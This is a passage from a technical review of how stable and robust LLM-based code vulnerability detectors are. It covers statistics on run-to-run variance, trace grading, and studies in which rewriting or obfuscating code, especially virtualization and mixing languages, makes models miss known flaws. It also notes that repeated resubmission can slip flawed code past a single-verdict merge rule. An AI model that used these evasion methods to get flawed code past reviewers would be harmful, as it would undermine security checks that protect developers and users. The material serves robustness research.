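|---|---|
| 2 | 82% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |

The detector that changed its verdict on 64.3% of skills was run three times on each skill. If it can give only two verdicts, then two of the three pairs of runs disagree for each skill whose verdict changed. The average disagreement between two runs is therefore about 43%, compared with 50% for verdicts chosen by coin toss.

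All of these measures reward a reviewer for repeating itself, right or wrong. A reviewer that calls everything vulnerable gets a perfect score.

Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, ran five configurations of Claude models five times each on ten small JavaScript projects and compared their reports with those of Snyk Code, a conventional static analysis tool. Of the 158 distinct findings that matched one of Snyk Code's, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that matched none, only 22 appeared in all five runs and 80 appeared in just one. Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort made only five of these unmatched findings, all of which appeared in more than one run, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort made 60, of which 37 appeared in just one.

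Snyk sells the tool that defined the reference set. The contrast between stable and unstable findings is also partly an effect of the scoring. A report matched the reference if it named the right type of flaw, regardless of location. Extra findings counted as the same only if the file and line also matched, so a model that reported one problem at line 12 and later at line 13 was scored as making two one-off findings. The gap is so large that scoring probably doesn't explain all of it.

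The same experiment shows that stability is a poor guide to accuracy. One project contained a function that built a database command from user input but only printed it, so there was nothing to attack. The models reported SQL injection there in all 25 runs.

Other recent measurements also show substantial variation, though they give no single figure for it. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) ran each model three times and found that none was consistent throughout, although Gemini came close. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) repeated a vulnerability scan ten times with gpt-5-mini as the judge of suspicious code. Of the findings that rested on several "buggy" judgments within a run, 73.0% appeared in all ten runs, compared with 15.8% of those that rested on one. *VeeReview* (2026) had a model score 19 pull requests three times each, and the overall score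 matched across all three for only five of them. Those scores measure how well a change comes with its own checks, not how secure it is.

The wording of the prompt can affect the consistency of a model's verdicts more than the temperature does. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection* (2025) tested models on whether two pieces of code do the same thing, submitting each input five times. Changing the temperature generally moved the consistency rate by less than 0.08, while changing the prompt moved it by more than 0.4 for Llama 3.1 and Mistral. A baseline measured with one prompt may therefore not hold for another.

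Some researchers measure correlation instead of agreement. In *Measuring Determinism in Large Language Models for Software Code Review*, Klishevich, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues (2025) gave four models from 2024 the same 70 Java changes five times at temperature zero, with questions such as how maintainable the code was. GPT-4o's maintainability answers correlated at 0.55 across runs, and Llama 3.2's at 1.00. Correlation doesn't detect a uniform shift, so if a second run marked every change exactly one grade lower, the two runs would correlate perfectly without agreeing on a single grade. The paper's comparison with human raters is also uneven, because its human figure describes the average of several raters, which is steadier than any one of them.

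### McNemar's test and small samples

The 10-point fall in the opening table might be luck. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the functions whose verdicts flipped. If the edit had no overall effect on detection, a flip would be as likely to go one way as the other. The question is then how often 20 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 15 to 5. The answer is 4.1%, which is under the customary threshold of 5%, so the researcher would call the fall statistically significant. Many papers use an approximation:

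$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(15-5)^2}{20} = 5.0$$

This corresponds to a probability of 2.5%. With so few flips, the exact calculation is safer.

McNemar's test remains valid despite run-to-run variation. If a function has the same chance of detection in both versions, random flips are equally likely to go in either direction, as the test assumes when there is no effect. But the test detects only a net shift. With 15 flips each way, it would provide no evidence of an effect, even if every flip were real and repeatable.

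A non-significant result doesn't show that an edit is harmless. Suppose the researcher had used 40 functions and found the same proportions, with six flips towards "safe" and two towards "vulnerable". Detection would again fall from 85% to 75%, but the probability of a split at least that uneven would now be 29%, so the result wouldn't be significant. An approximate 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of 24 points to a rise of 4, which is too wide to support the claim that the reviewer is robust to renaming.

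Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, works out how large a difference a test set can detect. The variance of a model's score has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \operatorname{Var}_x\big[\mathrm{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \mathrm{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

Here $A$ is the score on one question, $x$ is the question and $\epsilon$ is the randomness in the answer. The first term, data noise, arises because some questions are harder than others and the test contains only a sample of them. The second, prediction noise, arises because the model can answer the same question differently each time. For a reviewer that flags a flaw with probability 0.9, the prediction variance is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, half the 0.18 probability that two runs disagree.

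Wang calculates that two models with accuracy near 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if the analysis ignores which problems each one solved. Pairing the results by problem lowers the threshold to about 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang compares models, but the same method applies to comparing versions of the same code. It probably works even better there, because an original and a renamed copy are more alike than two models are.

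Repeated runs reduce only prediction noise, so running a model a hundred times on 40 functions does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing only 40 functions. Making ten edited copies of each function does not reduce it either. The 400 resulting comparisons are not independent, and if an experimenter enters them into McNemar's test as though they were, the result will look far more certain than it is.

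### Repeated tries and worst cases

An adaptive test gives the altered code many chances to slip past the reviewer, and luck accumulates. If each independent try has a 5% chance of a miss, the probability of at least one miss in 20 tries is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

The test therefore "succeeds" 64% of the time even if none of the edits has any effect. The same calculation applies to significance tests. A researcher who tests 20 edits that have no effect, each at the 5% level, has about a 64% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent.

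Re-running the winning input shows whether the edit made a miss more likely. If the chance of a miss is still 5%, 50 new runs should produce two or three misses. If the edit raised the chance to 60%, they should produce about 30. The original run doesn't count, because the experimenter chose the input for its miss in that run. A second control is to give the unaltered code 20 tries as well and compare the two success rates.

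If a project merges code after one favourable verdict and allows unlimited resubmissions, an attacker can keep resubmitting flawed code until the model misses the flaw by chance, without finding an edit that changes the verdict. That is a fault in the merging rule and isn't evidence of whether the model's reasoning is sensitive to names.

The calculation assumes that every try has the same 5% chance. If instead 5% of the functions fail every time and the rest never do, 20 tries find no more misses than one. Real reviewers lie somewhere between. In the ten scans that *The History Is the Detector* describes, a second run added 32 findings on average and a third added 18. Three runs recovered 75.8% of everything that the ten found together, and five recovered 85.7%. Here repetition worked in the defender's favour, as it would have for Heelan: at 8 successes per 100 runs, 20 runs have an 81%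 chance of finding the kernel flaw at least once. (Combining runs by majority vote is another matter, since the vote would nearly always go against a finding that rare.)

Worst-case measures count a flaw as caught only if the reviewer catches it under every edit in a set. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, call theirs complete resistance:

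$$\text{CR} = \frac{\text{flaws caught in the original and under every type of edit}}{\text{flaws caught in the original}}$$

The test covered six models and 5,000 flawed C and C++ functions, with five types of edit. The last column below is the product of the other two, and gives the share of all 5,000 flaws that a model still detected after every edit.

| Model | Caught in the original | Complete resistance | Caught throughout, of all flaws |
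|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| CodeAstra | 69.1% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 99.0% | 12.3% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 56.0% | 41.2% |

For five of the six models, complete resistance was 13% or less. GPT-5-mini's was much higher, so the results don't show that language models in general fail this test. The researchers checked that the edits preserved syntax and, on a subset, that the code still compiled. They didn't run the code, so they don't claim to have proved that its behaviour was identical.

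Complete resistance can't rise as a researcher adds types of edit, so a score from five types isn't comparable with one from ten. It also doesn't account for false alarms. GPT-5-mini flagged 54.4% of a separate set of 500 sound functions, and this high rate of false alarms may explain part of its lead.

Most of these figures come from single runs, and five edits give a reviewer five chances to miss a flaw at random. If a reviewer had a 5% chance of missing each flaw on any rerun, five harmless edits would reduce complete resistance to 77%. That could matter for GPT-5-mini, which the researchers had to run at its default sampling settings. But random variation can't explain the main result, because it should also have changed some verdicts from "safe" to "vulnerable". Every sound function that the models had labelled "safe" kept that label under every edit, including all 228 for GPT-5-mini.

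### Comparing traces

The simplest measure of similarity between two reasoning traces compares their characters. Let $d$ be the number of single-character insertions and deletions needed to turn trace $s$ into trace $t$:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d}{|s|+|t|}$$

"Negative lengths are rejected" and "negative lengths are not rejected" differ by four of their combined 62 characters, so they score 94% for similarity despite having opposite conclusions about whether the code is safe. "A value below zero gets past the check" means much the same as the second sentence but scores much lower against it.

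*Checkstyle+* (2025) used this kind of score to compare ten repeated coding-style reviews of the same Java files. The model kept adding unrequested recommendations, so the researchers computed the similarity both with and without them. A low score for the full text might have reflected only differences in these extra recommendations.

A better comparison breaks each trace into claims. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the sets of claims in two traces, their overlap is

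$$J = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}$$

Two traces that share three claims, and each make one claim the other doesn't, score 3/5, or 60%, whatever their wording. The difficulty is then deciding when two sentences make the same claim. The score also gives every claim equal weight, so traces that differ only in the decisive step, as the two `checked_len` traces largely did, can look similar.

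Agreement between trace and verdict needs another measure. A grader reads the trace $t_i$ with the final label removed and records the verdict $g(t_i)$ that it supports. If $v_i$ is the reviewer's actual verdict, the agreement over $n$ cases is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[g(t_i) = v_i\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The measure finds traces that prove a flaw and then answer "safe". It gives full marks to the `checked_len` trace, whose "safe" does follow from its false premise, and to any trace that merely rationalises the verdict.

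### Who grades the traces

Human annotators can check a trace against both the code and outside facts. Two security experts read explanations for Hu and colleagues and found that Claude Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge, such as a catalogued vulnerability, in 44% of its responses, and that 61% of those claims were wrong. Checking by hand is slow, and there were 512 responses to read.

Coders also disagree, and raw agreement between them flatters the result when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

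$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if each coder handed out labels at random in the usual proportions. If two coders each mark 90% of traces as sound, they would agree on 82% by chance. An observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.44.

Model judges are cheap enough to grade thousands of reasoning traces, but the choice of judge can change the result. Hu and colleagues asked three models to list the errors in the same 3,000 traces. Two listed about 10,000 errors each and the third about 21,000. The judge's instructions also affect the result. When the researchers had the same judge assess each explanation first as a whole and then in eight stages, the two assessments differed on whether it contained an error in 57% to 76% of cases, depending on the judge.

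Ordinary software can do most of the grading when the reviewer fills in a structured record, as in the audit by Hu and colleagues. They tested the grading by planting known errors in records. The software caught every planted error in how the program's state changed from one step to the next. GPT-4.1, judging the same records, caught between 0% and 50% of these errors, depending on the type of flaw. The software did worse on wrong or missing variables and operations, missing between 32% and 47% of them. Requiring a structured record can also affect the results, because a reviewer that has to list every pointer may reason differently from one that writes freely. In addition, one of the six models produced an unusable record about a quarter of the time.

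Structured checking is weakest at catching assumptions based on misleading names. Software can't determine whether "a validated length" is a fair reading of the code or an assumption taken from the name, so Hu and colleagues use a model judge for that check. GPT-4.1 detected 20% to 47% of the unsupported assumptions they had planted, while Mistral Large detected 90% to 100%. Two researchers who graded the same traces with different judges could therefore get very different estimates of how often a name misled the reviewer.

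## Rewriting 100 test programs without changing their flaws

Lu and colleagues asked ten models for both a verdict and the cause of the flaw, and gave full credit only when both were right. They used two collections of code. With the first, taken from real projects, they measured how often a correct verdict came with a wrong explanation. The second contains small synthetic programs, each in its original form and after a heavy rewrite that leaves the flaw in place.

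### Right verdict, wrong cause

The real-world collection has 114 flaws from the CVE catalogue, covering 26 types. The code for each appears in a flawed and a repaired version, which makes 228 samples. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) argues that earlier studies caused some of the faulty explanations by withholding context from the rest of the project. That objection has less force here because the models also received such context, such as the functions that call the one under review and the definitions of its data types.

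To grade explanations, the researchers needed a reliable account of what caused each flaw. GPT-5 drafted these accounts from the CVE record, the repair and the developers' discussions. For 100 of the 114 flaws, two of the researchers worked out the cause from the project's own material without seeing the draft, and their conclusions matched it every time. For the other 14, GPT-5 had marked the evidence as unclear or conflicting, and people determined the cause. The researchers dropped another 80 flaws whose cause they couldn't determine, so the collection leaves out some of the least clear cases.

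Each model received two prompts containing the code. The basic prompt asked whether the code was vulnerable, while the guided prompt named the type of flaw and asked whether the code had it. For both prompts, the model returned a verdict and a statement of the root cause, and GPT-5 judged whether that statement matched the reference. The wording could differ, but a statement that blamed the wrong variable or gave a generic warning did not match. Because GPT-5 judged only the stated cause, a response with a mistake partway through its reasoning could still count as a match.

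Ten models each reviewed 228 samples under two prompts, giving 4,560 answers. The verdict was correct in 2,394 of them (52.5%), barely better than guessing. In 725 of those correct answers (30.3%), the reasoning was wrong. An earlier version of the paper reported this share as 36.4%.

Among correct verdicts of "vulnerable", the share that gave the wrong cause is probably higher than 30.3%. The scoring doesn't examine the explanation behind a correct "safe", so if the researchers counted the 725 cases by the same rule, all of them involve flawed code. The percentage divides those cases by all 2,394 correct verdicts, including verdicts of "safe". If half of the correct verdicts were "vulnerable", about 61% of that half gave the wrong cause.

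The judge's errors have little effect on this result. Experts checked 400 of its decisions and found it wrong on 9% of the mismatches and 1.5% of the matches. Correcting only for the false mismatches would reduce their total from 725 to about 660, or 27.6% of the correct verdicts.

### How the score treats a wrong explanation

The researchers recalculate recall, precision and F1 after sorting each answer by its stated cause as well as its label:

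| Code | Verdict | Stated cause | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Vulnerable | Match | True positive |
| Flawed | Vulnerable | Mismatch | Missed flaw |
| Flawed | Safe | Not graded | Missed flaw |
| Repaired | Safe | Not graded | Correct "safe" |
| Repaired | Vulnerable | Mismatch | False alarm |
| Repaired | Vulnerable | Match | Correct "safe" |

The second row matters most. A reviewer that labels flawed code "vulnerable" but points to a harmless line gets the same score as one that calls the code safe. By contrast, the last row lets a reviewer flag repaired code without penalty if, for example, its explanation identifies the repair.

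Take again the reviewer that flags 80 of 100 flawed functions and 30 of 100 sound ones, for an F1 of 0.76. Now suppose it named the right cause for only 50 of the 80, and none of the 30 alarms qualifies for forgiveness. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{50}{100} = 50\% \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{50}{50+30} = 62.5\% \qquad F_1 = 0.56$$

The precision figure overstates how reliable the reviewer's alarms are, because the scoring counts 30 badly explained alarms as missed flaws, which don't lower precision. The reviewer raised 110 alarms and explained 50 of them (45%) correctly. A developer who read all 110 reports would find the other 60 misleading.

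Reasoning recall is a sensible measure for someone who wants to repair code, but it is less suited to measuring flips. If it falls after an edit, the model may have changed its verdict to "safe", or it may still be answering "vulnerable" but giving the wrong cause.

### Programs with known flaws, rewritten

For the robustness test, Lu and colleagues used Juliet, a large collection of short programs. Each was written to contain one flaw, so researchers know the right answer in advance. According to NIST, the US standards institute, the National Security Agency's Center for Assured Software developed Juliet and first released it in 2010.

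Juliet programs also contain hints that reveal their flaws. In one example from the dataset *juliet test suite c 1 3*, the function's name ends in `_bad`, a variable is called `dataBadBuffer`, and a comment beginning with "FLAW" explains the mistake. The researchers removed these hints from both the original and rewritten versions. Otherwise, renaming would have removed them from the rewritten version alone, and a lower score would have reflected only the loss of the hints.

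The researchers then rewrote 100 programs with 26 kinds of edit. Some edits rename functions and variables or insert code that never runs. Others restructure the program by splitting a loop in two, turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, or moving a calculation into a separate function. The researchers locked the lines that contain the flaw so that a rewrite couldn't repair it by accident. They also compiled the rewritten programs and checked them by hand.

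The earlier version of the paper prints one program before and after. Without its padding, the original does this:

```cpp
long *data = new long[100];
delete[] data;
printLongLine(data[0]);
```

The program frees a block of memory and then reads from it, a flaw known as use after free. The rewritten program is more than twice as long. It asks for `math_func1(100, 4, 4)` numbers instead of 100, where `math_func1` adds its first two arguments and subtracts the third, so the result is still 100. Three `while` loops fill the array where one `for` loop did before. The program still frees the memory and reads from it afterwards. (The rewrite isn't perfectly faithful, though. As printed, it stores 11 in every position where the original stores 5.)

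Most models identified the flaw in the original program. Given the rewritten program, Llama 3.1 8B warned that `math_func1` might return a huge or negative number and cause an unsafe allocation. DeepSeek-V3 found no obvious vulnerability and described the memory as properly allocated and released. Both answers count as missed flaws, although only DeepSeek-V3 gave the verdict "safe".

These changes are substantial. The list of edits comes from CodeMorph, a tool that Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built to disguise test code that a model may have seen in training. Three of them also worked on the Juliet experiment. In a pilot, the team made each of the 26 edits separately to two code samples and asked an older model, StarCoder, to complete the result. Accuracy stayed at 94.3%, and they concluded that single edits had too little effect. CodeMorph therefore stacks edits, choosing combinations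 that make the new text as different from the old as possible. Code completion is a different task from security review, but the pilot is a reason not to attribute the Juliet results to edits as small as renaming a variable.

Stacking the edits also makes it impossible to tell which one caused a wrong verdict. The rewrites affect both the names and the logic. The printed example uses bland names, with nothing like `checked_len`, and has no comment falsely claiming that a check was done. The experiment mostly tests whether a reviewer can follow code that is harder to read.

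### What happened to the scores

With the basic prompt, the mean reasoning F1 across the ten models fell by 26.7 percentage points, half its original value. When the prompt named the type of flaw, the mean fell by 14.5 points. The table gives five of the models and the mean of all ten, in per cent.

| Model | Basic, original | Basic, rewritten | Type named, original | Type named, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
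| QwQ-32B | 89.1 | 72.1 | 88.7 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 | 22.9 | 96.0 | 80.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.8 | 12.0 | 68.9 | 44.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0 | 24.1 | 51.5 | 57.8 |
| Mean of all ten | 53.5 | 26.8 | 62.0 | 47.5 |

The researchers class the first three as reasoning models and the other two as standard ones. With the basic prompt, the reasoning models lost more points on average than the standard models but still ended with much higher scores.

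F1 hides what kind of mistake the models made. The published recall and precision figures are exact enough to work back to the number of programs behind them. For the basic prompt, they give:

| Model | Flaws correctly explained, original | Flaws correctly explained, rewritten | False alarms, original | False alarms, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 41 of 49 | 31 of 51 | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36 of 50 | 24 of 52 | 10 | 7 |
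| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38 of 50 | 12 of 52 | 22 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29 of 50 | 6 of 52 | 33 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 of 50 | 14 of 52 | 38 | 50 |

Each version of the test also had about 50 sound programs. Gemini wrongly flagged 41 of the rewritten ones as vulnerable. It presumably flagged most of the rewritten flawed programs too, in which case most of its 40 "missed" flaws were in programs that it flagged for the wrong reason. An attacker seeking a verdict of "safe" would then have gained little from the rewrites. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly flagged only seven of the rewritten sound programs, so many of its 28 misses were probably verdicts of "safe". Although its F1 score fell less than Gemini's, the change in its verdicts may be more dangerous. Confirming this would require the raw verdicts.

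Naming the type of flaw in the prompt raised Gemini's F1 on rewritten code from 22.9 to 80.0 and cut its false alarms from 41 to 5. Gemini could evidently follow much of the rewritten code when given a type of flaw to look for. With the basic prompt, it seems to have flagged something else, much as Llama flagged `math_func1`. Lu and colleagues suggest that naming the type focuses a model's attention on the relevant features. It also gives away part of the answer, since a model told that the flaw is a use after free only has to locate it. QwQ-32B, however, scored lower on rewritten code when the prompt named the type.

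F1 rose in only one of the 20 comparisons, that of Claude Sonnet 4 with the flaw type named. On the rewritten programs, the model explained 41 flaws correctly instead of 26, but its false alarms rose from 25 to 49, so it flagged almost every sound program and was no better at telling sound programs from flawed ones. In this test, a reviewer that always answers "vulnerable" and gives a plausible explanation of the named flaw can get a respectable F1.

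The paper reports no repeated runs, temperature or random seeds, so it's unclear how much the scores would vary between identical runs. The samples are also small. QwQ's share of correctly explained flaws fell from 84% to 61%, and a rough 95% confidence interval for that fall runs from 6 to 40 points. The two versions also contain slightly different numbers of flawed programs. Individual rows are therefore uncertain. The overall fall is much more certain, because 19 of the 20 comparisons went down and random variation shouldn't favour the original version.

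The original scores may have been high partly because the programs were familiar. Juliet has been public since 2010, and some of these models have very likely seen its programs, or close relatives, in training. Removing the hints would not stop a model from recognising a familiar pattern, but the CodeMorph edits are designed to. Part of the fall in scores may therefore come from lost familiarity. Models would have less familiarity to lose on real code, which a reviewer usually hasn't seen before. In the earlier version of the paper, Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 all scored below 50% on the real-world collection when they also had to identify the cause correctly, compared with about 70% to 75% on the original Juliet programs with the basic prompt.

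GPT-5's grading is another weak point in this half of the study. Its error rates of 9% and 1.5% come from answers about the real-world collection. The study does not report how accurately GPT-5 graded explanations of the rewritten Juliet programs, where unfamiliar names and extra functions could cause errors in grading as well as in review.

### Twelve ways to get the explanation wrong

To find out what goes wrong in the explanations, two researchers read the 400 sampled answers and developed a set of labels as they went, a method called open coding. After a pilot of 40, they labelled the remaining 360 independently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, which is high for this kind of work. They ended up with twelve failure modes in four groups:

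| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Focus | Starting from, or concentrating on, code that has nothing to do with the flaw |
| Code comprehension | Losing track of where data goes; misjudging which branches or loops run; misreading the logic inside one function; misreading what happens across function calls or in outside systems |
| Logic | Ignoring evidence against the conclusion; mistaking a surface feature for the cause; starting from a false assumption; contradicting an earlier statement |
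| Generation | Inventing code that isn't there; building an elaborate attack on weak clues; padding the answer with boilerplate |

Code comprehension and logic errors were the most common, and Llama's answer about the rewritten program contains both. The call `math_func1(100, 4, 4)` can only return 100, but Llama treated its result as unknown, so it misunderstood what happens across a function call. It then made a logic error by attributing the program's flaw to that call, when the flaw lay elsewhere.

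The false assumptions category is closest to the `checked_len` example. An example program in the earlier version of the paper has a function called `is_safe`, which looks for `../` in a file path but never checks the path's length. The program then copies the path into a 100-character buffer. A reviewer that trusted the function's name would assume the length was fine and miss the overflow.

Misreading a branch led to further errors, and so did misunderstanding what a piece of code did. In the second case, the model often fell back on matching surface patterns and flagged whatever looked dangerous. In response, the researchers developed DAGVul, a training method that requires the model to state which earlier steps each reasoning step depends on.

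Still, two errors in one answer don't prove that the first caused the second. A difficult function could lead to both independently, and a model that had already settled on "vulnerable" might make several bad arguments for it. The labels also describe mistakes on real code that nobody had rewritten, so they are useful for studying faulty explanations in general but not for identifying which kind of mistake a rewrite triggers. Identifying that would require labeling the answers to both versions of the same program and comparing them.

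## Nineteen kinds of code obfuscation on fifteen models

*A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it is harder to read but behaves the same. Software companies obfuscate code to protect it from copying, and malware authors do it to get past scanners. Li, Li and colleagues made a separate altered copy of each file for each edit or small group of related edits, whereas Lu and colleagues stacked many edits in each program.

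Li and colleagues sort 19 techniques into three classes:

| Class | What it changes | Harmless example | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | How the text looks | The name `total` becomes `a1` | 8 |
| Data flow | How the program stores and reaches its values | The number `7` becomes `3 + 4` | 8 |
| Control flow | The structure that decides which lines run, and when | A line goes inside `if (1 < 2)`, which is always true | 3 |

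The renaming edit replaces names with meaningless strings, and the comment edit deletes comments. Neither adds a false claim, so the experiment doesn't test misleading names such as `checked_len`.

### Twelve altered copies of every file

The test set has 565 files with known flaws: 210 in Python, 143 in C, 84 in C++ and 128 in Solidity, a language for programs that run on a blockchain. The Solidity files average 35 lines and cover nine types of flaw. The files in the other languages average between 172 and 256 lines and cover many more types.

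GPT-4o produced twelve altered copies of each file. Fifteen models from the Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and OpenAI families then reviewed the plain file and all the copies. The twelve models with published sizes range from 7 billion to 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. This produced 101,700 comparisons between a plain file and an altered one.

Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, graded each review on a four-level scale:

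| Score | What the reviewer reported | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No flaw | Failure |
| 2 | One or more flaws, but not the known one | Failure |
| 3 | Only the known flaw | Success |
| 4 | The known flaw and others | Success |

Li and colleagues describe this scale as covering a flaw's presence, type and location, but their definition of success requires only that the reviewer report a flaw of the right type. A reviewer that correctly reports a buffer overflow but gives the wrong line could apparently still succeed. The judge was also one of the fifteen models tested, so it graded its own reviews.

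In the paper, a result is a "downgrade" when its score falls from 3 or 4 on the plain file to 1 or 2 on the altered copy, and an "upgrade" when its score rises from 1 or 2 to 3 or 4. Either can happen without a change in the verdict, because a reviewer that scores 2 has still called the file vulnerable.

### Nearly as many gains as losses

The second column below shows the fifteen models' average success rate on plain code. The last column shows the share of results that got worse, divided by that average.

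| Language | Success on plain code | Got worse | Improved | Share of original successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solidity | 58% | 10.7% | 8.1% | 18% |
| C++ | 19% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 48% |
| C | 15% | 8.4% | 7.1% | 58% |
| Python | 17% | 7.5% | 6.7% | 44% |

Across all comparisons, about 8.7% of results got worse and 7.1% improved, so nearly 16% changed, while the overall success rate fell by less than two percentage points.

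Li and colleagues conclude that Solidity reviews are the most sensitive to obfuscation, and they suggest that models have seen too little Solidity in training. The last column points the other way. A result can get worse only if the model found the flaw in the first place, so

$$\text{share that got worse} = \text{success rate on plain code} \times \text{share of those successes lost}$$

The models found most of the Solidity flaws, which gave them more successes to lose, and they kept about four in five of them. In C they found few flaws and lost more than half of those. (Some of this contrast may be luck, since a reviewer that rarely finds a flaw is less likely to repeat the success on any second attempt.)

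### Which edits did the most harm

The most harmful edit was virtualization, a control-flow technique that turns a program into instructions for an invented machine and adds an interpreter to run them. Li and colleagues report an attack success rate of about 80% for virtualization on C and C++. Mixing programming languages came next, at about 75%. They don't define this rate, but it seems to be the share of originally detected flaws that the models missed after the edit. DeepSeek-R1, for example, found 24% of the C++ flaws in plain code and 5% after virtualization, a loss of about four-fifths.

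The three classes are a poor guide to how much harm an edit does. The layout class includes mixing languages along with much milder edits such as renaming. On the same C++ files, DeepSeek-R1 found 18% of the flaws after renaming and 7% after an edit that moved part of the work into another language. It still found 24% after control-flow flattening, a seemingly drastic edit that breaks a program into blocks and has a central loop choose the next one.

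Virtualization rarely made the code look safe. DeepSeek-V3 reported some flaw in 82% of the plain C files and named the right type in 17%. After virtualization, it reported a flaw in 99% but named the right type in 1%. The custom virtual machine may have distracted the model from the original flaw, or the interpreter may have had flaws of its own.

Some rewrites may also have removed the original flaw, which would make a correct review look like a missed flaw. GPT-4o did all the rewriting, and turning a 250-line C file into a virtual machine is hard for any programmer. Li and colleagues say they checked all 6,780 altered files by hand and corrected the errors. That is over a million lines if the rewrites were as long as the originals. They don't report compiling the files or running tests on them, and flaws often depend on a detail that is easy to overlook, such as whether a length is signed.

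Li and colleagues also found that the models were more likely to miss a flaw when the altered file was shorter or simpler than the original, which makes this worry more serious. They infer that simplification removes context the models rely on. But GPT-4o may also have shortened some files by leaving out part of the program. Running both versions on an input that triggers the flaw would distinguish between these explanations.

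### How an edit can improve detection

If `checked_len` had a meaningless name instead, a reviewer might be more likely to notice that nothing rejects negative values. Li and colleagues similarly attribute the improvements to edits that remove misleading surface cues, so the reviewer can concentrate on the code itself.

DeepSeek-R1 found 29% of the C flaws in plain code and 35% after GPT-4o deleted the comments, but on the C++ files the same edit lowered its success rate from 24% to 20%. Comments can mislead a reviewer about one flaw and help it find another, so deleting them all should help with some flaws and hurt with others.

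Misleading cues can't explain every gain. DeepSeek-V3 found 24% of the Python flaws in plain code and did better on eight of the twelve sets of altered copies. Its best result, 31%, came from an edit that changed only spacing and line breaks, which don't indicate whether the code is safe.

A simpler explanation is that the reviewer reported more flaws of every kind. A score of 4 counts as a success even if the right finding comes with many wrong ones, so a longer list is more likely to succeed. Obfuscation did make many models more likely to report a flaw. After renaming, for example, the share of C files in which Qwen2.5-14B reported any flaw rose from 39% to 80%. Li and colleagues scored only flawed files, so they did not measure how many false alarms the same edits would cause on sound code.

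Chance probably also explains some of the 16% of results that changed, since verdicts can vary even at temperature zero. The researchers set the temperature to 0.00001, treated that as removing randomness, and report no repeated runs.

All twelve comparisons use the same review of the plain file, so the design also magnifies the effect of chance in that review. If a model misses a flaw there by bad luck and then finds it in every altered copy, the miss counts as twelve improvements. A lucky success can likewise count as up to twelve losses. DeepSeek-V3's broad gains in Python could be explained by an unusually bad single pass through the plain files.

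Results for memory errors, unchecked calls and faulty access control were among those that most often got worse and also among those that most often improved. Li and colleagues suggest that detecting these flaws depends on context and subtle code patterns, which an edit can either hide or expose. Chance changes in borderline reviews would produce the same overlap, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

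### Two coding agents

Li and colleagues also tested GitHub Copilot running GPT-5 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5-Codex. These agents add their own instructions and tools to a model. For each language, the researchers chose the five files on which the ordinary models' results had worsened most and the five on which they had improved most, 40 in all.

The agents generally found more flaws than the ordinary models, with Python as the main exception, but they still failed on some of the same edits. Codex found all five flaws in one group of plain Solidity files, but only two after GPT-4o rewrote parts of the files in assembly, a language close to machine instructions.

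The paper contradicts itself on whether the agents were also steadier. One passage calls them substantially more robust than the ordinary models, but the summary of the same results says obfuscation affected both to an almost identical extent. The comparison is unfair in any case. The researchers picked files because the ordinary models had changed their results on them, so those models were bound to look unstable.

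To find out why Copilot did poorly on Python, the team replaced its GPT-5 with DeepSeek-V3. Copilot then performed about as well as DeepSeek-V3 alone, so the team attributed the poor results to GPT-5 rather than to Copilot's framework. But this part of the test used only five Python files, so a single file could change a success rate by 20 percentage points. Under four of the edits, the modified Copilot scored 20 points lower than DeepSeek-V3 alone, because of the same file each time.

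### The boundary at 8 billion parameters

According to Li and colleagues, models with fewer than 8 billion parameters were much more likely to get worse under obfuscation, and size above that point made little further difference. Only two of the fifteen models are smaller than that, both 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, and the two at 8 billion are Llama models. A gap between these pairs could come from other differences between Qwen and Llama, so it is weak evidence for a size threshold.

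In their summary of the findings on models, Li and colleagues reverse the claim, writing that larger models were often less stable than smaller ones. Both statements could be true if they use different measures, because a large model that finds many flaws can lose more of them in total but a smaller share. Li and colleagues don't say which measure each statement uses.

### What happened to the reasoning models

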